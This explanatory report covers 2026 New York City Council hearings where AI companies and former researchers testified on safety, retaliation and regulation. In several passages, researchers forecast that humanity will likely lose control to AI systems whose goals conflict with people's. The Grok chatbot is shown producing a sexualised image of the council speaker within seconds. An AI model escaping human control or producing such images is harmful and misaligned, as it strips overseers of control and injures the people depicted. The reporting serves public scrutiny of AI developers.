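The New York City Council questioned four of the five main developers five days after Altman's absence from the Senate. Its speaker, Julie Menin, had issued no subpoenas in her first eight months, according to City & State New York's *Where are the subpoenas Julie Menin touted?* (2026). In September she threatened to subpoena AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI then agreed to testify under oath, according to Key4biz's *AI, New York convoca i big sotto giuramento*. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, had not responded, so Menin subpoenaed it, Stan (2026) reported on 29 September in *'These firms owe it to the public'*.

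SpaceXAI replied by letter that it wanted to work with the city but would not attend the hearing. The full council held the hearing without the company on 5 October, and it lasted nearly ten hours.

Menin asked the companies to quantify the risk of the worst catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, answered, "I don't know." She added that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was "remotely acceptable", according to Dugan, a reporter for The Wall Street Journal. An oath adds little to an answer like this, since nobody could show that the witness believed in a different percentage. Asked about Altman's recent remark that the world should accept some bad things for the benefits of AI, Dwyer said some risks were clearly unacceptable but as many people as possible should have the technology.

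Dwyer's answer on retaliation was even less useful. When council members asked about the three researchers OpenAI had just dismissed, she said under oath that she had not been involved in the decision and didn't know whether sharing information was the reason. She said she did know that the company had strong policies against retaliation. Her testimony revealed less than OpenAI's earlier statement to the press, which said the researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information.

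Dwyer may have been truthful. When a party to a federal lawsuit deposes a company on listed topics, the company must prepare its representative to answer questions about them. A company has no such duty at an ordinary council hearing and can send someone who knows the policy but nothing about the case. Legislators who want to learn why a company dismissed an employee would do better to call the executive who approved the dismissal.

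Menin also asked all four companies to commit under oath not to release a model that failed an internal or outside safety test, according to Swissinfo's *SpaceX testifica ante el Concejo Municipal de Nueva York*. If a company agreed, releasing a model after a failed test would contradict its sworn testimony. Neither Swissinfo nor Dugan reports how the companies answered.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation and forecasts

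Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced on 8 September that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. Hawley wrote to OpenAI the next day and cited warnings Anthropic researchers had made that week, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Coxon told the New York council that, on the current path, humanity would "more likely than not" lose control to AI, and that this could end in extinction. He had previously said that AI could destroy humanity by 2030, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*. His three years in two laboratories make him well informed about how fast the technology is improving, but these claims are forecasts, and other researchers with similar experience disagree about the odds.

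He was closer to his own experience when he said that AI systems were close to being able to do research that people used to do, including research on improving themselves, because he could have watched colleagues hand over such work. His charge that the companies are "extremely reckless" is a judgement about priorities. He was in a good position to make it, but an example would make it stronger. In the testimony that Dugan and CBS News quote, he doesn't mention any test that Anthropic skipped or any warning that a manager ignored.

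Neither account includes a direct reply from Anthropic to Coxon, nor does ABC News's report on his resignation. At the hearing, Anthropic was among the companies that supported outside evaluators and other safeguards. A company can support these and still be racing, so Anthropic's position does not answer his main accusation. Anthropic testified under oath the same day, and the council could have asked it about specific releases during Coxon's time there.

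Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, testified remotely. Turner said that the United States was racing "to build and grow our own adversary here at home", meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's. He, Kokotajlo and Coxon had worked at three of the leading developers between them, so their agreement shows that these fears extend beyond one unhappy team. In Dugan's account, however, all of them were mainly warning about the future.

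### SpaceXAI testifies after all

SpaceXAI had not agreed to testify in response to the subpoena when the council warned that it would ask a New York court to enforce it. The company agreed two days later, according to TVN24's *Wezwali firmę Muska. SpaceX będzie tłumaczyć się z AI*. Gabriela Castillo Madrid, who works on government affairs for SpaceX, appeared by video before the council's technology committee on 16 October.

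Devin Kim, who is suing xAI, also testified, repeating allegations from his lawsuit. He added a new figure, saying that only three of the company's 200 technical employees had worked on AI safety training while he was there, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. Staff lists could quickly confirm or disprove this if the two sides agree on which jobs count as safety work. Swissinfo's *Nueva York considera «inaceptables» las explicaciones de SpaceX* reported that he also said the company considered "tasteful nudes" acceptable.

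Castillo Madrid testified that she knew nothing of Kim's dismissal or his allegations. Menin told reporters afterwards, "I believe she is lying even under oath," according to *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026). It would be surprising if someone in Castillo Madrid's job had missed a lawsuit that had been in the news since June, especially when its plaintiff was appearing at the same hearing. But Menin offered no document showing that Castillo Madrid had heard of the case, such as an email briefing her for the hearing.

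Castillo Madrid defended the company's commitment to safety. Menin then showed that its chatbot, Grok, could produce a sexualised image of her within seconds. Castillo Madrid said the safety team could investigate the incident. The demonstration was probably the strongest evidence of the day, because it did not depend on either witness's memory.

The council is considering ten AI bills, one of which would give whistleblowers a share of the penalties collected from AI companies that break the law. None of these bills had become law when the hearings ended, and a city's power to regulate is limited.

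### An admission in Australia

At an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October, an OpenAI executive reportedly accepted that the company's response to a breach had been inadequate. Dwyer had made no comparable concession in New York the day before. A company seldom concedes a failing to legislators unless it believes it is real or too obvious to deny, so the concession deserves more weight than a general assurance about strong policies.

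The admission is still narrow, because a company that admits to responding badly has not admitted that it caused the breach or that its staff had warned it beforehand. It may also be of little use in an Australian court, where the law generally prevents litigants from relying on the truth of what a witness told parliament. A lawyer suing OpenAI in California would not face that rule in the same way and could at least question the executive about the admission at a deposition.

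### What changes in January 2027

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November 2026. From 3 January they will choose committee chairs, schedule hearings and control most subpoenas. Hawley will lose his chairmanship. If Casar becomes a chair or persuades one to act, his requests for logs could become demands that OpenAI must answer.

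The new majority will find it harder to punish a company that refuses to comply. Criminal contempt cases go to the Justice Department, which will still answer to President Trump, and he has said he is "100% in favor" of advanced AI. The Senate can go to court itself, as it did against Backpage. Most companies would probably negotiate first, since losing in court would bring worse publicity than handing over emails.

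Democrats have made many promises about investigations, and the firmest are about Nvidia. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on 1 December, has said they will investigate both the chipmaker's leadership and the Trump administration. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said his committee would investigate how Nvidia's chips reached China. The promises that Hendrix and Jackson recorded between 24 November and 1 December were about Nvidia, Google's dealings with schools, and companies that supply surveillance technology to the government, not about how AI developers treat employees who raise safety concerns.

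National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) expects Democrats to hold hearings and request documents on AI incidents and model testing early in 2027. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, has proposed independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. But as of early December, no incoming chair appears to have announced a subpoena for the warnings that OpenAI employees reportedly gave before the Hugging Face attack, or for the records of the three researchers' dismissal.

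It is also unclear which committee would do the work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. A new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety plans to examine incidents, but caucuses cannot issue subpoenas.

House Democratic committee leaders have asked five AI developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies can ignore the request for now. A subpoena would only partly solve that, because it is much better suited to obtaining existing records than to imposing a permanent duty to report, which would need a law. With 56 seats, Senate Democrats would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. The bill would then need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override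 his veto.
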